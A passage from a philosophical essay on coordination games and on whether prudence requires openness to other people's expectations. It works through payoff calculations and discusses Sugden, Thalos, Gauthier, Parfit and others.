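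Suppose Ann and Bob are going to a talk. Ann expects it to start at nine minutes past the hour and Bob at three minutes past, and each knows what the other expects. They care a little about being on time and a great deal about arriving together. If each puts a weight of 0.1 on the expected starting time and 0.9 on the other's arrival time, then

- Ann's arrival time = 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × Bob's arrival time
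- Bob's arrival time = 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × Ann's arrival time.

Solving the two equations gives arrival times of about 6.16 minutes past the hour for Ann and 5.84 for Bob. As they care more about arriving together, both times approach six minutes past, halfway between their original expectations. If they cared only about arriving together, any shared time would be an equilibrium, but even a slight wish to be punctual leaves only one equilibrium.

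Ann still expects the talk to start at nine minutes past, and Bob still expects three minutes past, even though their compromise looks like averaging with equal weights. The value of agreeing gives them a reason to change what they do, but no reason to think the talk will start at six minutes past.

In a larger group, the effect can pass along a chain. If Ann mainly wants to match Bob, and Bob mainly wants to match Charlie, then Ann has to consider what Bob expects Charlie to expect. Golub and Morris consider people who share the same information but start with different, openly known views. They find that if matching matters far more than accuracy, everyone settles near a weighted average of those views. A person's view carries more weight the more others want to match them, directly or through other people. Influential people need not be better informed. Golub and Morris even describe a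 "tyranny of the least-informed", in which a group settles on what its worst-informed member expected at first, although everyone has precise private evidence of the best action.

The two justifications are closest when the expectation is about the agents' own behaviour. If Ann and Bob both come to expect that they will keep left, and both act on this, they make it true, whereas sharing a belief about when a talk starts does not make that belief true. Wanting to agree can then support a belief as well as a choice, provided each has reason to think the other will move too. Repetition also makes more sense here, because the agents still want to close any gap that remains.

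### Perspective-taking

Anna can take Ben's perspective without knowing what he expects. Suppose the clock tower dominates the view from where she is standing, but awnings hide it from the part of the market where she last saw him, and the entrance is easy to see from there. She would go to the clock tower if she assumed that he would reason as she does, but to the entrance if she pictured the market from where he is. The entrance is the right choice unless he is doing the same for her. Nobody has told her what he expects, so she has no expectation of his to average with her own or defer to.

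The two people can differ in how they think instead of in their surroundings. In Thalos's example, a parent looks for a lost toddler in places that would attract a toddler. It wouldn't help the parent to work through the toddler's reasoning as if he were a small adult. Skyrms's deliberators do consider each other's calculations, but each assumes that the other follows the same kind of rule.

A Bayesian could welcome perspective-taking as a good way of making predictions. If Anna pictures the market from Ben's side, becomes more confident that he will go to the entrance, and goes there for that reason, she has found and used evidence. Thalos thinks perspective-taking involves more than this, because it depends on psychological capacities as well as reasoning. This view becomes controversial if it allows that seeing what stands out to Ben can properly move Anna to act without first giving her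 a belief about what he will do.

### Deference

An agent defers when another's expectation determines what she does, without her weighing it against anything else she knows. Anna can defer to Ben while still believing that he is wrong. Deferring therefore differs from averaging their expectations with all the weight on Ben's, which would change Anna's belief.

Suppose Anna has learned from the stallholder that Ben expects her at the entrance. She then sees the police close the entrance and move everyone there towards the clock tower. If she treats Ben's expectation as evidence of where he will be, the new information outweighs it and she goes to the clock tower, but if she defers to his expectation, she still tries to get to the entrance. Deference looks foolish here, since she wants to meet Ben and not merely to be where he expected her.

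Deference can still be useful as a policy. If Ben knows that Anna will go wherever he expects her to go, he can settle on a place without working out her reasoning, which ends the circle of expectations. But this works only if Ben can settle on a place and Anna can find out which one. If each is waiting to learn what the other expects, neither has a basis for choosing. Deference is also the form of openness most vulnerable to the objection that the agent has given up governing herself.

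### Demand

Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, explains how a prediction about someone can turn into a demand on them. He starts from two of Lewis's conditions for a convention, that everyone conforms to a pattern of behaviour and that everyone expects everyone else to conform. His third condition is that everyone who conforms would rather have all the others conform than have any one of them fail to.

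Keeping left on British roads meets all three, because every driver who keeps left wants every other driver to keep left too. Sugden argues that such a pattern creates a normative expectation, meaning that people come to see conforming as a moral obligation. He traces this to the resentment people naturally feel when they have good grounds for expecting something of another person, and that person deliberately does otherwise and harms them. Bystanders who follow the same pattern sympathise with the person harmed.

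Sugden's argument does not depend on Lewis's other condition, that everyone prefers to conform if the others do, so a normative expectation can apply to someone who would gain by ignoring it. Suppose a lorry driver is further from the narrow bridge than an oncoming car, but can see that the car's driver is timid and will brake if she keeps going. If she treats what she knows about him as evidence of what he will do, she has reason to keep going, but if she treats his expectation that she will follow the first-on rule as a demand, she has reason to give way.

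Sugden's account, which he bases on Hume's, is meant to explain why people feel obliged to meet others' expectations. It does not show that someone who feels no obligation is making a mistake. If the lorry driver does not care about the other driver's resentment or about the rule, she may have no prudential reason to stop.

Many people do care, however, and Sugden notes that some later theories of motivation include a wish to confirm others' expectations. Suppose the lorry driver gains 1 from going first but loses 3q from disappointing the other driver, where q is his probability that she will give way. She should then give way whenever q is above one third. Her reason to give way grows as he becomes more confident that she will. His expectation now affects what she wants as well as what she believes, but she still chooses her best reply.

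Bicchieri uses the term "normative expectations" differently from Sugden. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, describe her view that people prefer to follow a social norm provided they believe both that others will follow it and that others think it ought to be followed. Normative expectations are beliefs of the second kind. Sugden bases the claim on Anna on a well-founded prediction about her, whereas Bicchieri separates the prediction from the judgement. If Anna knows that Ben thinks she ought to be punctual but is sure she will be late, she has a normative expectation in Bicchieri's sense. When she turns up late, she has not frustrated any prediction of his, so Sugden's explanation of resentment does not apply.

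### Conformity, imitation and obedience

The same behaviour can have different causes, so an onlooker could mistake openness for something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* criticises accounts that identify norms with recurrent patterns of behaviour, and accounts that look only at normative beliefs and expectations, because both explain conformity only partially at best. Openness differs from conformity, imitation and obedience in what the agent responds to, and each can lead to a different choice.

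A conformist does what most people around her do. Suppose nearly everyone in Ann's building keeps left, but Bob, a visitor, is plainly about to pass on the right and expects her to do the same. A conformist would keep left and block him. If Ann responds to his expectation, she will move to the right and let him pass, even though hardly anyone else in the building keeps right.

Fitting in with what another person expects can mean doing the opposite of what that person does. On the narrow bridge, a driver who imitated the oncoming driver would keep going because he kept going, and the two would meet in the middle. To fit in with his expectations, she has to stop and let him cross.

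Being open to someone's expectations is different from obeying their orders. Suppose Ben shouts across the crowd that Anna must go to the clock tower, but he has known her for years and is sure she will do the opposite of what he tells her. He therefore expects her at the entrance and goes there himself. Anna will miss him if she obeys, so if she knows what he expects, she will ignore the order and meet him at the entrance.

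## The argument from prudence when failure would be disastrous

Missing each other at a market is usually only a nuisance. But suppose that Anna will soon need insulin and that Ben has her only supply in his bag. If they go to different places, she could become dangerously ill. It may now seem reckless for her to rely on her own guess about where he will go. The argument that she should let his expectations shape hers runs as follows:

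1. Failing to match would be disastrous for the agent.
2. Private prediction of what the others will do does not secure a match.
3. Openness to the others' expectations makes a match more likely.
4. The agent has no safer means of avoiding the disaster.
5. Prudence therefore requires the agent to be open to the others' expectations.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Thalos comes closest to it, because she recommends perspective-taking as a matter of prudence, but her case does not depend on how bad failure would be. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* (2021), which discusses Vanderschraaf's work on convention, observes that when people play certain games repeatedly with no known last round, their expectations can easily fail to match and leave them with a disastrous outcome. But the remedy it discusses is convention, and people who share a convention may not need to find out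 what the others expect.

The argument also assumes that prudence requires agents to take the best available means to their aims, provided that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. This assumption follows closely from what prudence is, but the premises are more doubtful and are easiest to test by assigning numbers to the loss.

### What the size of the loss changes

Let a match be worth 1 to Anna and a mismatch minus L, so that L measures how bad it would be to miss Ben. If p is her probability that he will go to the entrance, her expected payoffs are

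- entrance: p − L(1 − p)
- clock tower: (1 − p) − Lp.

Subtracting the payoff for the clock tower from the payoff for the entrance gives (2p − 1)(1 + L). Since 1 + L is positive, the entrance is better whenever p is above one half, whatever L is. If Anna thinks Ben is 60 per cent likely to go to the entrance, she should go there whether she would lose a few minutes or her life by missing him. If she thinks he is equally likely to go to either place, the danger gives her no reason to prefer one. This is why the kidnapper's threat of death did not help Sally choose a colour.

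The result depends on a mismatch being equally bad wherever Anna ends up. Suppose there is a chemist beside the clock tower, so that missing Ben there would do her no harm, while missing him at the entrance would still mean a loss of L. She should then go to the entrance only if p is above (1 + L)/(2 + L), which is about 0.999 when L is 1,000. The danger now changes her choice, and it may also help Ben. If he knows about the chemist, he can work out that she will probably go to the clock tower, and go there himself. They would then coordinate because one mistake is worse than the other, and Anna would not need to know what Ben expected.

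When a mismatch is equally bad either way, L still matters to the question of what sort of person it pays to be. Let q be the chance that Anna and Ben match, given how she usually makes up her mind. Her expected payoff is q − L(1 − q), which equals q(1 + L) − L. If becoming more open raises her chance of a match from q to q', she gains

(q' − q)(1 + L).

Anna would hear the stallholder's report that Ben expects her at the entrance 90 per cent of the time if he were heading there and 20 per cent of the time if he were not. If she goes to the entrance when she hears the report and to the clock tower when she doesn't, she will find him 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if she guesses. The improvement is worth 0.7 when L is 1 and about 350 when L is 1,000. Even an improvement from 98 to 99 per cent is worth about 10 when L is 1,000, so Anna would have good reason to put some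 effort into achieving it. If openness lowers her chance of a match, as it sometimes does, a larger L increases the resulting loss in the same way.

These figures strongly support asking the stallholder, but asking is a way of predicting what Ben will do, and Gilbert does not object to it. The premise that private prediction does not secure a match is therefore ambiguous. If "private prediction" means prediction that ignores Ben's expectations, the premise is plausible, but the argument then shows only that Anna should use his expectations as evidence. If it means prediction from all the evidence she can get, including what he expects, the argument works only if openness gives her a better chance of a match than the best prediction would.

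As long as Ben's choice does not depend on how Anna makes hers, she has no better way to meet him than to go where, on all her evidence, he is more likely to be. If she averages her expectations with his, or defers to him, and ends up somewhere else, her chance of meeting him goes down. Openness to his expectations can improve her chance in two ways. It can bring her evidence she would otherwise have missed, as when she pictures the market from where Ben is standing. It can also change what he does, because he knows how she makes up her mind and can plan around it.

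### When there is a safe way out

Now suppose the market has a first-aid tent with insulin. If Anna goes there, she will be safe but won't find Ben. Let this outcome be worth 0, halfway between a good result and a mildly bad one. Trying to meet Ben is then worthwhile only if q(1 + L) − L is at least 0, so q must be at least L/(1 + L).

| Loss from a mismatch (L) | Lowest chance of a match at which trying is worthwhile |
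|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 99 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | about 0.999 |

People ordinarily coordinate at a rate well below the highest of these. In Schelling's matching game, 36 of 42 people named heads, so someone who named heads against a random member of that group would have matched six times in seven. At that rate, playing the game is worth about 0.71 when L is 1 but minus 142 when L is 1,000, so anyone who could decline to play at the higher L should do so. Lewis chose similarly when he kept his $10 instead of trusting 999 other men to pay.

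The tent also limits how much openness can be worth. Without the tent, raising the chance of a match from 0.9 to 0.99 is worth about 90 when L is 1,000. With the tent, the same improvement is worth nothing, because Anna should go to the tent in either case. If openness raised her chance to 0.9995, she should look for Ben, but her expected payoff would be only about 0.5. However large L is, she can't gain more than 1 from being open, since the tent guarantees her 0 and finding Ben is worth 1.

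This is awkward for the argument, because its first premise is about disaster and its fourth is that there is no safer means. The worse failure would be, the more attractive any way of avoiding the risk becomes, and the more the argument depends on there being none. It helps the argument a little that most safe options have some drawback. If the tent were so far away that going there was worth minus 100, Anna should try to find Ben whenever her chance of success was above about 0.9, and openness could be worth up to 101. The value of openness is still limited by how bad her best alternative is, so the size of the disaster matters only when she cannot avoid the risk of it.

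Anna and Ben had alternatives to openness besides leaving. They could have agreed on a place that morning, or each carried some insulin. *Conventions Morals and Strategy* suggests that people who face the same problem repeatedly can rely on a convention. A driver who keeps left in Britain needs to believe that the oncoming driver will keep left too, but she can learn this from watching traffic, without asking what he expects of her.

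Sally, by contrast, can't decline, because the kidnapper has told her that she must press a button. She also can't speak to Joe or rely on any practice they share. In a situation like hers, it's true that no safer means is available, and anything that raised the chance of a match would be enormously valuable. But she can't find out what Joe expects, so openness can help her only if it works without a report of his expectations. Thalos's account is most useful to the argument on this point.

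### Friends, toddlers and impulses

Thalos rejects the assumption, shared by Gilbert and her opponents, that Sally needs a reason to press red before it can be rational to press it. In Thalos's own example, two friends lose each other in a crowd. They cannot work out where to go from first principles, because the answer depends on what they were doing when they got separated. If the place where they met is close by, each may find herself heading back to it. If their destination is closer, they may go there, or to a landmark in between that draws them both more strongly.

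On Thalos's account, the prominent place gives each friend an impulse to go there. An impulse is a pressure on the will, not a reason, and a person can follow it, resist it or set it aside. Following it is rational as long as no compelling reason counts against it. A friend who heads back to the meeting place is following this impulse, not acting on a prediction that the other will be there. Afterwards she may say she believed the other would do the same, since they saw the situation the same way, but she did not use this belief in deciding.

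Gilbert showed that prominence is not a reason to choose an option. Thalos accepts this but replies that a choice can be justified without a reason, so Sally can press red simply because she is drawn to it and knows of nothing against it.

The parent looking for a lost toddler may also feel drawn to the place where he last saw his son, but he should set that impulse aside and take his son's perspective. He can be confident that his son is not taking his perspective in return. Thalos thinks two friends also need to take each other's perspective, but that this is easy to miss because each would end up in the same place if she assumed the other was like her. She therefore recommends the prominent option only when everyone trying to coordinate feels the same impulse towards it, and when taking the others' perspective strengthens that impulse.

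She adds that a parent who treated his toddler as a copy of himself would deserve blame, and asks why we should require less of someone looking for a friend. Here she comes closest to claiming that prudence requires openness. But the toddler case by itself does not show that perspective-taking is anything more than good prediction. The parent could look first near fountains and pigeons simply because he believes small children go towards them. The case does show that he would predict badly if he used himself as the model.

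Impulses help Sally more, because she has no belief about Joe to act on. If red draws her, Thalos can explain why she isn't irrational to press it. But that doesn't make a match more likely. Sally and Joe will go free only if red draws him too, and it may not. Suppose she imagines herself in his cell and finds that red would draw her there as well. If she takes this as evidence that Joe will press red, she has an ordinary reason to press it herself. Otherwise, it is hard to see why it should make her more willing to follow her impulse. Thalos's condition that perspective-taking should reinforce the impulse therefore seems to reintroduce prediction.

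The size of the loss also affects when an impulse is safe to follow. Thalos permits people to follow an impulse unless they have a compelling reason against it. With L at 1,000 and a first-aid tent nearby, Anna has such a reason not to follow her impulse to go to the entrance, unless she is almost certain Ben will be there. She may still follow it when little is at stake or when she has nowhere safer to go.

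### Degrees of freedom

Thalos describes successful coordination as a reduction in degrees of freedom, a term she borrows partly from physics, where it means the number of independent ways a system can vary. If Anna and Ben choose separately, they have two degrees of freedom and can end up in any of four combinations of places. If they act together, they have one, because they either both go to the entrance or both go to the clock tower. Similarly, voters who would otherwise choose independently may come to vote on party lines, which reduces their degrees of freedom to two if there are two parties.

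Two friends share the one degree of freedom that remains, since each adjusts to the other. A parent gives it up entirely to his toddler, who goes where he likes while the parent adjusts. Thalos counts the toddler as freer, although only the parent can plan and control himself, because by freedom she means the absence of constraint. The parent can tie his movements to his son's because he can keep to a plan. Schelling had noticed a similar advantage in weakness. In his parachutist game, the player who knew the other's position did all the walking.

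People's actions can be linked in this way without the people forming a group mind. Thalos considers an objection by the economist James Buchanan, who held that only individuals choose and act. She answers that her account requires only that what one person does depends on what the other does. If Anna and Ben each tossed their own coin to choose a place, they would meet half the time, but if they both went by the same toss, they would always meet.

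Thalos's account does not explain how Anna and Ben, who are in different parts of a crowded market, would arrange to use the same coin. She accepts that reducing degrees of freedom takes work and can go wrong in many ways. She thinks the capacity to see things from other people's point of view can help, but she does not claim that it is necessary or sufficient. So her account gives only qualified support to the premise that openness makes a match more likely. If two friends each left the choice to the other, both would be left waiting, which is why the premise is most secure in cases like the toddler's, where it is obvious who has to adjust.

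People may become disposed to coordinate long before they need to. Thalos and Andreou (2009), in *Of Human Bonding*, argue that people form bonds that change how they behave, so that a larger unit can sometimes coordinate its members. They think some of these larger units are themselves agents, and that the cooperation they produce need be neither selfish nor altruistic. If Anna and Ben have such a bond, they may already be disposed to coordinate with each other when they get separated. Sally and Joe are strangers, and it is too late for them to form such a bond.

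The calculations with L also depend on the number of degrees of freedom. In *Research*, an annotated list of her publications, Thalos describes a 2014 paper in which she argues that no decision theory can be used to reach a verdict without assumptions about this number. The comparison between the entrance and the clock tower assumed that Ben's choice could vary independently of Anna's. If their choices were linked, so that they had only one degree of freedom, a mismatch would be impossible and L would drop out of the calculation. They would be choosing between two matches, each worth 1. But Anna cannot link their choices by calculating as if they were linked.

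### Whether prudence requires openness or only permits it

In *Units of Decision*, Thalos asks who or what prudential advice is for. She compares this with the question in evolutionary biology of whether natural selection acts on genes, organisms, groups or something else. She answers that prudential advice can apply to anything that has a utility of its own, so there may be one directive for Anna and another for Anna and Ben as a pair. If the two conflict and Anna can follow either, prudence gives her no basis for choosing between them.

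The prisoner's dilemma is a clear case of such a conflict. In the version Thalos uses, two people get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. But if they treat themselves as a unit and add their payoffs, they get 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. On Thalos's view, a person who decides as an individual and a person who decides as part of the pair can both be rational. Caring about each other would not remove the conflict, because two people who each cared only about the other's interests could face a dilemma of the same form.

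Thalos argues that nobody can criticise a choice of unit without taking a unit for granted. To show that Anna has made a mistake, a critic would have to point to an aim that her choice goes against, but the dispute is over whether the aims that count are hers alone or the pair's. Thalos also denies that we should test the choice directly by how well it serves individual aims. Pointing out how much Anna stands to lose therefore cannot show that she must decide as part of a pair, which rules out one way of completing the argument from disaster. *Units of Decision* supports at most the claim that she may decide that way.

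It leaves open what Anna should do if she decides as an individual. Her aim is then fixed, and on Thalos's account prudence governs the means to it. If picturing the market from Ben's side would raise her chance of finding him from 50 to 80 per cent, and she has no better option, she would be imprudent not to do it. Prudence can therefore require perspective-taking without requiring anyone to think as a member of a group. As with any other means, it requires perspective-taking only when that would help and no safer option is available.

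### From a useful disposition to a rational act

The formula (q' − q)(1 + L) measures the value of being a certain kind of person, over all the occasions on which Anna might get separated from Ben. Even if being that kind of person is valuable overall, it doesn't follow that acting in character is rational every time. Gauthier (1994) defends this kind of inference in *Assure and Threaten*, using a story about two farmers adapted from Hume.

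One farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a week later. Both would do better if they harvested together. The neighbour will help if he expects help in return, but the farmer is about to retire to Florida and will gain nothing by returning the favour once his own crops are in. He is also a poor liar, and the neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If the farmer always does whatever will be best for him from that moment on, he knows that he won't return the help, so he cannot sincerely say that he will. He harvests alone and does worse than he could have.

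Gauthier concludes that the farmer has the wrong view of rationality. He thinks we should judge a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes if he uses it, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the actions it leads to. An action is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it, even if another action would be better at the time. On this view, the farmer should help his neighbour. Gauthier gives the same answer to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. Someone offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. By morning you will either have the money or not, so drinking it gains you nothing. Kavka thinks drinking the toxin could not be rational, but Gauthier thinks it is, because only someone who would drink it can form the intention and get the money.

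Anna's situation is usually easier than the farmer's. If she leads Ben to expect her at the entrance, he will go there, so she will want to go there too and won't be tempted to back out. The useful disposition doesn't lead to the best act only when openness would take her somewhere she no longer expects to find him. That can happen if she has a policy of deferring to Ben and the police close the entrance.

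Gauthier thinks it can be rational to break a commitment. If someone promises to meet a friend tomorrow come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, he can rationally break the promise. Gauthier's test is whether keeping the commitment will leave a person better off than if he had never made it. A policy can pass this test even when a single commitment would fail. In one of his examples, a farmer will get 5 if he harvests alone. If he gives an unconditional assurance that he will return his neighbour's help, and keeps it, he has an 80 per cent chance of getting 8 and a 20 per cent chance of getting 0. The average is 6.4, so the assurance looks worthwhile. But if the farmer is unlucky, keeping his word will leave him worse off than if he had never given it, so he can't be sure of keeping a single assurance judged on its own. If he has a policy of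 giving such assurances, he can expect to gain 14 over ten harvests, and he loses only 5 in an unlucky one.

A policy of openness could also pass Gauthier's test. Suppose Anna has gained 50 over the years by deferring to Ben, but today deferring will take her to the closed entrance while he waits at the clock tower. Without the policy, she would have gone to the clock tower and gained 1. If she loses 1 from a mismatch, she is still 48 ahead of where she would have been without the policy, so by Gauthier's test she may go to the entrance. If she loses 1,000, she ends up 951 behind, and she should abandon the policy.

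Gauthier reaches the same limit in discussing threats. He had earlier defended nuclear deterrence as rational, but he now argues that a rational person cannot sincerely make what he calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on her if it failed and she carried it out. The loss would exceed everything she had gained from making threats, so she would have no reason to carry it out. Since she can foresee this, she cannot sincerely intend to. By the same reasoning, Anna cannot sincerely adopt a policy of going wherever Ben expects her, whatever the consequences. Gauthier's theory supports acting on a useful disposition when the possible loss is moderate, but not when the act itself would bring about disaster.

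### Parfit's objection

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that a disposition can be good for us to have, and rational to acquire, but irrational to act on. He finished the paper in 1994 in reply to a different piece by Gauthier, though several of its examples also bear on *Assure and Threaten*.

In one example, you and I are alone on a desert island, and neither of us can hide our intentions. You keep threatening to set off a bomb unless I do what you want. To avoid becoming your slave, I make myself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. If I ignore this threat too, we will both die. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational for me to ignore it. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if I still have reason to believe that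 acquiring it made my life go better.

Parfit then supposes that I would have died some time ago if I had not become a threat-ignorer, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has made my life go better overall by giving me some extra years. But if I give you the coconut, I will soon be free, and Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational to die instead. The example is also a problem for the test in *Assure and Threaten*. Even if I die today, I will have done better than if I had never adopted the policy of ignoring threats, so by that test I should keep the coconut. Comparing the present loss with past benefits rules out many disastrous acts, but not all.

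Parfit also describes a case from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber has no reason to stay. While the drug lasts, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational. Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour was rational too, because it convinced the robber. But if the robber saw the man take the drug and knew what it did, burning the manuscripts achieved nothing. Parfit concludes that the man needed only to be in that state, and that what he did as a result was an unwelcome side effect.

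The farmer needs his neighbour to believe that he will return the help, and returning it is a burden that comes later. Anna, by contrast, has to go to the entrance to meet Ben there, so her disposition is usually useful because she acts on it. When the police have closed the entrance, going there is only a side effect of being someone who defers. Parfit would say that it may have been rational for her to become that person, but that she should now go to the clock tower. This seems right, and with L at 1,000 Gauthier's test gives the same result. Anna can also make a habit of deferring except when an entrance is closed, and Ben can still plan around that habit as long as they both notice the closure.

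Parfit's criticism also applies to the idea that Anna should change her beliefs because agreement would be useful. He distinguishes practical reasons for a belief, which concern the benefits of holding it, from epistemic reasons, which concern whether it is true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only those called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, they would benefit from the belief, but it would still be false. Thalos gives practical reasons a larger role. In *Why We Believe* (1999), she argues that it is sometimes in a person's interests to accept a proposition so that others will recognise that she has accepted it, and that forming beliefs need not always aim at truth.

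Her proposal could help when people can observe each other. If Ben can tell that Anna has become convinced they will meet at the entrance, he has a reason to go there, which will help make her conviction true. But they have lost sight of each other in the market, so however firmly Anna convinces herself, Ben won't know, and her conviction gives him no reason to go to the entrance.

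## When openness causes failure, exploitation or a worse outcome

Two people who can see each other may still fail to coordinate because both are too accommodating. Suppose Ann steps to her left in a corridor and Bob steps to his right, so they block each other. Each can now tell what the other expected. Ann expected Bob to step to his left, and Bob expected Ann to step to her right. If each defers to the other's expectation, Ann moves to her right, Bob moves to his left, and they block each other again. Anyone who assumes that openness makes a match more likely is considering only one person's openness.

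### When both give way

Suppose that after a mismatch Ann changes sides with probability r and Bob, independently, with probability s. They pass at the next attempt if exactly one of them changes, which has the probability

r(1 − s) + s(1 − r).

If they are equally ready to give way, this becomes 2r(1 − r).

| Each person's chance of changing sides (r) | Chance of passing at the next attempt | Average number of further attempts needed |
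|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | they never pass |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 0 | they never pass |

Two people who always change sides do as badly as two who never do, and if both have the same r, their chance of passing each other is at most one half. But if Ann never changes sides and Bob always does, they are certain to pass.

The formula also equals s + r(1 − 2s), so becoming more willing to give way helps Ann only if Bob changes sides less than half the time. If he changes sides 80 per cent of the time, raising her own rate from 20 to 80 per cent lowers their chance of passing from 0.68 to 0.32. If a mismatch meant a loss of 1,000, the change would leave her about 360 worse off on average. This is a serious problem for the argument from disaster, because its advice is the same for everyone. Real walkers usually get past each other because one moves a moment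 before the other, but two identical machines might move at the same moment.

Changing sides in a corridor takes almost no effort, but other changes are expensive. In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey (2024) model two players, such as departments of one organisation, who want compatible platforms but must pay to change the ones they use. Each therefore has a reason to leave the change to the other. Suppose Ann and Bob have incompatible platforms and one attempt left to match. A match is worth 1 and changing costs 0.5. If Bob changes with probability s, Ann's expected payoff is 1 − s − 0.5 if she changes and s if she doesn't. These are equal when s is one quarter. If both change with that probability, they match only 37.5 per cent of the time.

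### Matching without shared labels

People who face the same coordination problem repeatedly can use their failures to find matching choices. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) works out how two players with identical preferences should do this, even when they have no common labels for their options. For example, two people might sit in separate rooms, each with a panel of unmarked buttons. Each button matches one on the other panel, but neither person can tell which. They cannot agree to press "the left one", and nothing determines which of them should give way, so both have to follow the same strategy.

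Goyal and Janssen (1996) argue in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* that this implies that, with two options, each player should choose at random with equal probabilities until they match. They can then keep those choices or alternate between the two matching pairs. The chance that they still haven't matched after five rounds is 1 in 32.

With three options, two people can be certain of a match by the second round. Suppose Anna and Ben get separated twice in a market with an entrance, a clock tower and a fountain, none more prominent than the others. The first time, each picks a place at random, so they have a one-in-three chance of meeting. If Anna goes to the entrance and Ben to the clock tower, and each later learns where the other went, both should go to the fountain next time because it is the only place neither of them chose. If each instead went where the other had gone before,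 they would miss each other again. With only two places, a failed first attempt means that each place has been chosen once, so neither stands out.

*Learning How to Cooperate* also describes cases in which players should sometimes begin with a dominated option, meaning one that does worse than some other option whatever the partner does, in the hope of creating a useful precedent. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) later extends the idea of using past choices to tell options apart. It examines a "loop avoidance" rule, under which players choose so that each round reduces the game's symmetries, roughly the options they cannot tell apart.

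Goyal and Janssen doubt that individual rationality is enough for players to coordinate. After a first match with two options, the players would keep matching for ever if both repeated their choice or both alternated. But if Ann repeated while Bob alternated, they would fail in the next round. The players need a higher-level convention to choose between the two rules. This difficulty doesn't arise with three options, because one rule is uniquely best, but with four options, or with six or more, several rules are again equally good. Most people would probably repeat what worked, and Goyal and Janssen think rational learning requires this kind of shared background.

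Even when there is only one best rule, people don't reliably find it. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000) found evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited both the mental demands on players and the information they received. Irrelevant information and a more complex task could both hinder this learning.

### When both wait

A mismatch can also last because each person expects the other to give way. Suppose Anna and Ben get separated at the market every Saturday, and she always goes to the clock tower while he always goes to the entrance. She is sure that he will eventually switch to the clock tower for good, and each week she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that he will do so that day. His failure to appear is consistent with her theory, so she still puts the chance at two-thirds the next Saturday. She therefore keeps going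 to the clock tower forever, which is her best reply each time given her beliefs.

Goyal and Janssen use an example of this form to question a result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule will eventually predict each other correctly, provided, roughly, that they have not ruled out in advance what the other is actually doing. Anna has ruled out what Ben is doing, but if she had initially given just a 1 per cent probability to his never changing, and kept the rest of her theory, she would go to the entrance after four failures. Goyal and Janssen reply that there are far more possible patterns of behaviour than anyone can give a positive probability to, so Anna would need some reason to include the right one.

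That objection matters if the aim is to derive coordination from rationality alone. It matters less for practical advice, because an ordinary person who had waited at the clock tower for several Saturdays would probably consider that Ben might never come. Anna fails because she isn't open enough, since she never treats his behaviour as evidence against her theory of him.

### The price of always giving way

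When interests conflict, openness can guarantee a match but leave one person with a poor share of the benefits. Suppose again that Anna prefers the entrance and Ben the clock tower. Each gets 2 for meeting at their preferred place, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for a mismatch. If Ben always goes where Anna wants, they always meet at the entrance, and after ten meetings she has 20 and he has 10. Taking turns would have given them 15 each, but Anna has no reason to take turns once she knows that Ben will give way.

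Ben may be sensible to give way, since he would get nothing if both held out. The game also has an equilibrium in which each randomly goes to their own preferred place two-thirds of the time. They then meet only four times in nine on average, and each gets an average payoff of two-thirds, which is less than Ben gets by always giving way.

The threat of disaster makes his position weaker. Let a mismatch cost L, and let p be Anna's probability that Ben will go to the entrance. Going there herself is worth 2p − L(1 − p), and going to the clock tower is worth (1 − p) − Lp. She should insist on the entrance if p is above

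(1 + L)/(3 + 2L).

This threshold is one third when L is 0 and almost one half when L is 1,000. If she thinks Ben is 60 per cent likely to hold out for the clock tower, she should insist on the entrance when L is below 1 and give way when it is above 1. As the possible loss grows, her choice should depend less on her preference for the entrance and more on what she predicts Ben will do. Anyone who can convince others that he will not give way can therefore expect them to do so.

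Schelling saw that an inability to yield can be an advantage. If a lorry's brakes have visibly failed as it approaches a narrow bridge, an oncoming driver will stop even if they have priority. This works only if the other driver sees the problem and can still stop, so two drivers who had both disabled their brakes would collide.

Ben could protect himself by giving way only if Anna gave way last time. This is sensible when missing each other wastes a few minutes. But if he would lose 1,000 from a mismatch, carrying out the policy would mean accepting that loss over a difference of 1, and Anna may doubt that he would do it. Gauthier's argument against apocalyptic threats also applies to Ben. So the people with the strongest prudential reason to be open are also the easiest to exploit.

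### Small conflicts of interest

Schelling expected focal points to work despite a conflict of interest when the gain from matching was large compared with the amount in dispute. But players of his own game with prizes of $3 and $2 did only slightly better than chance. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested the idea by comparing equal prizes with slightly unequal ones.

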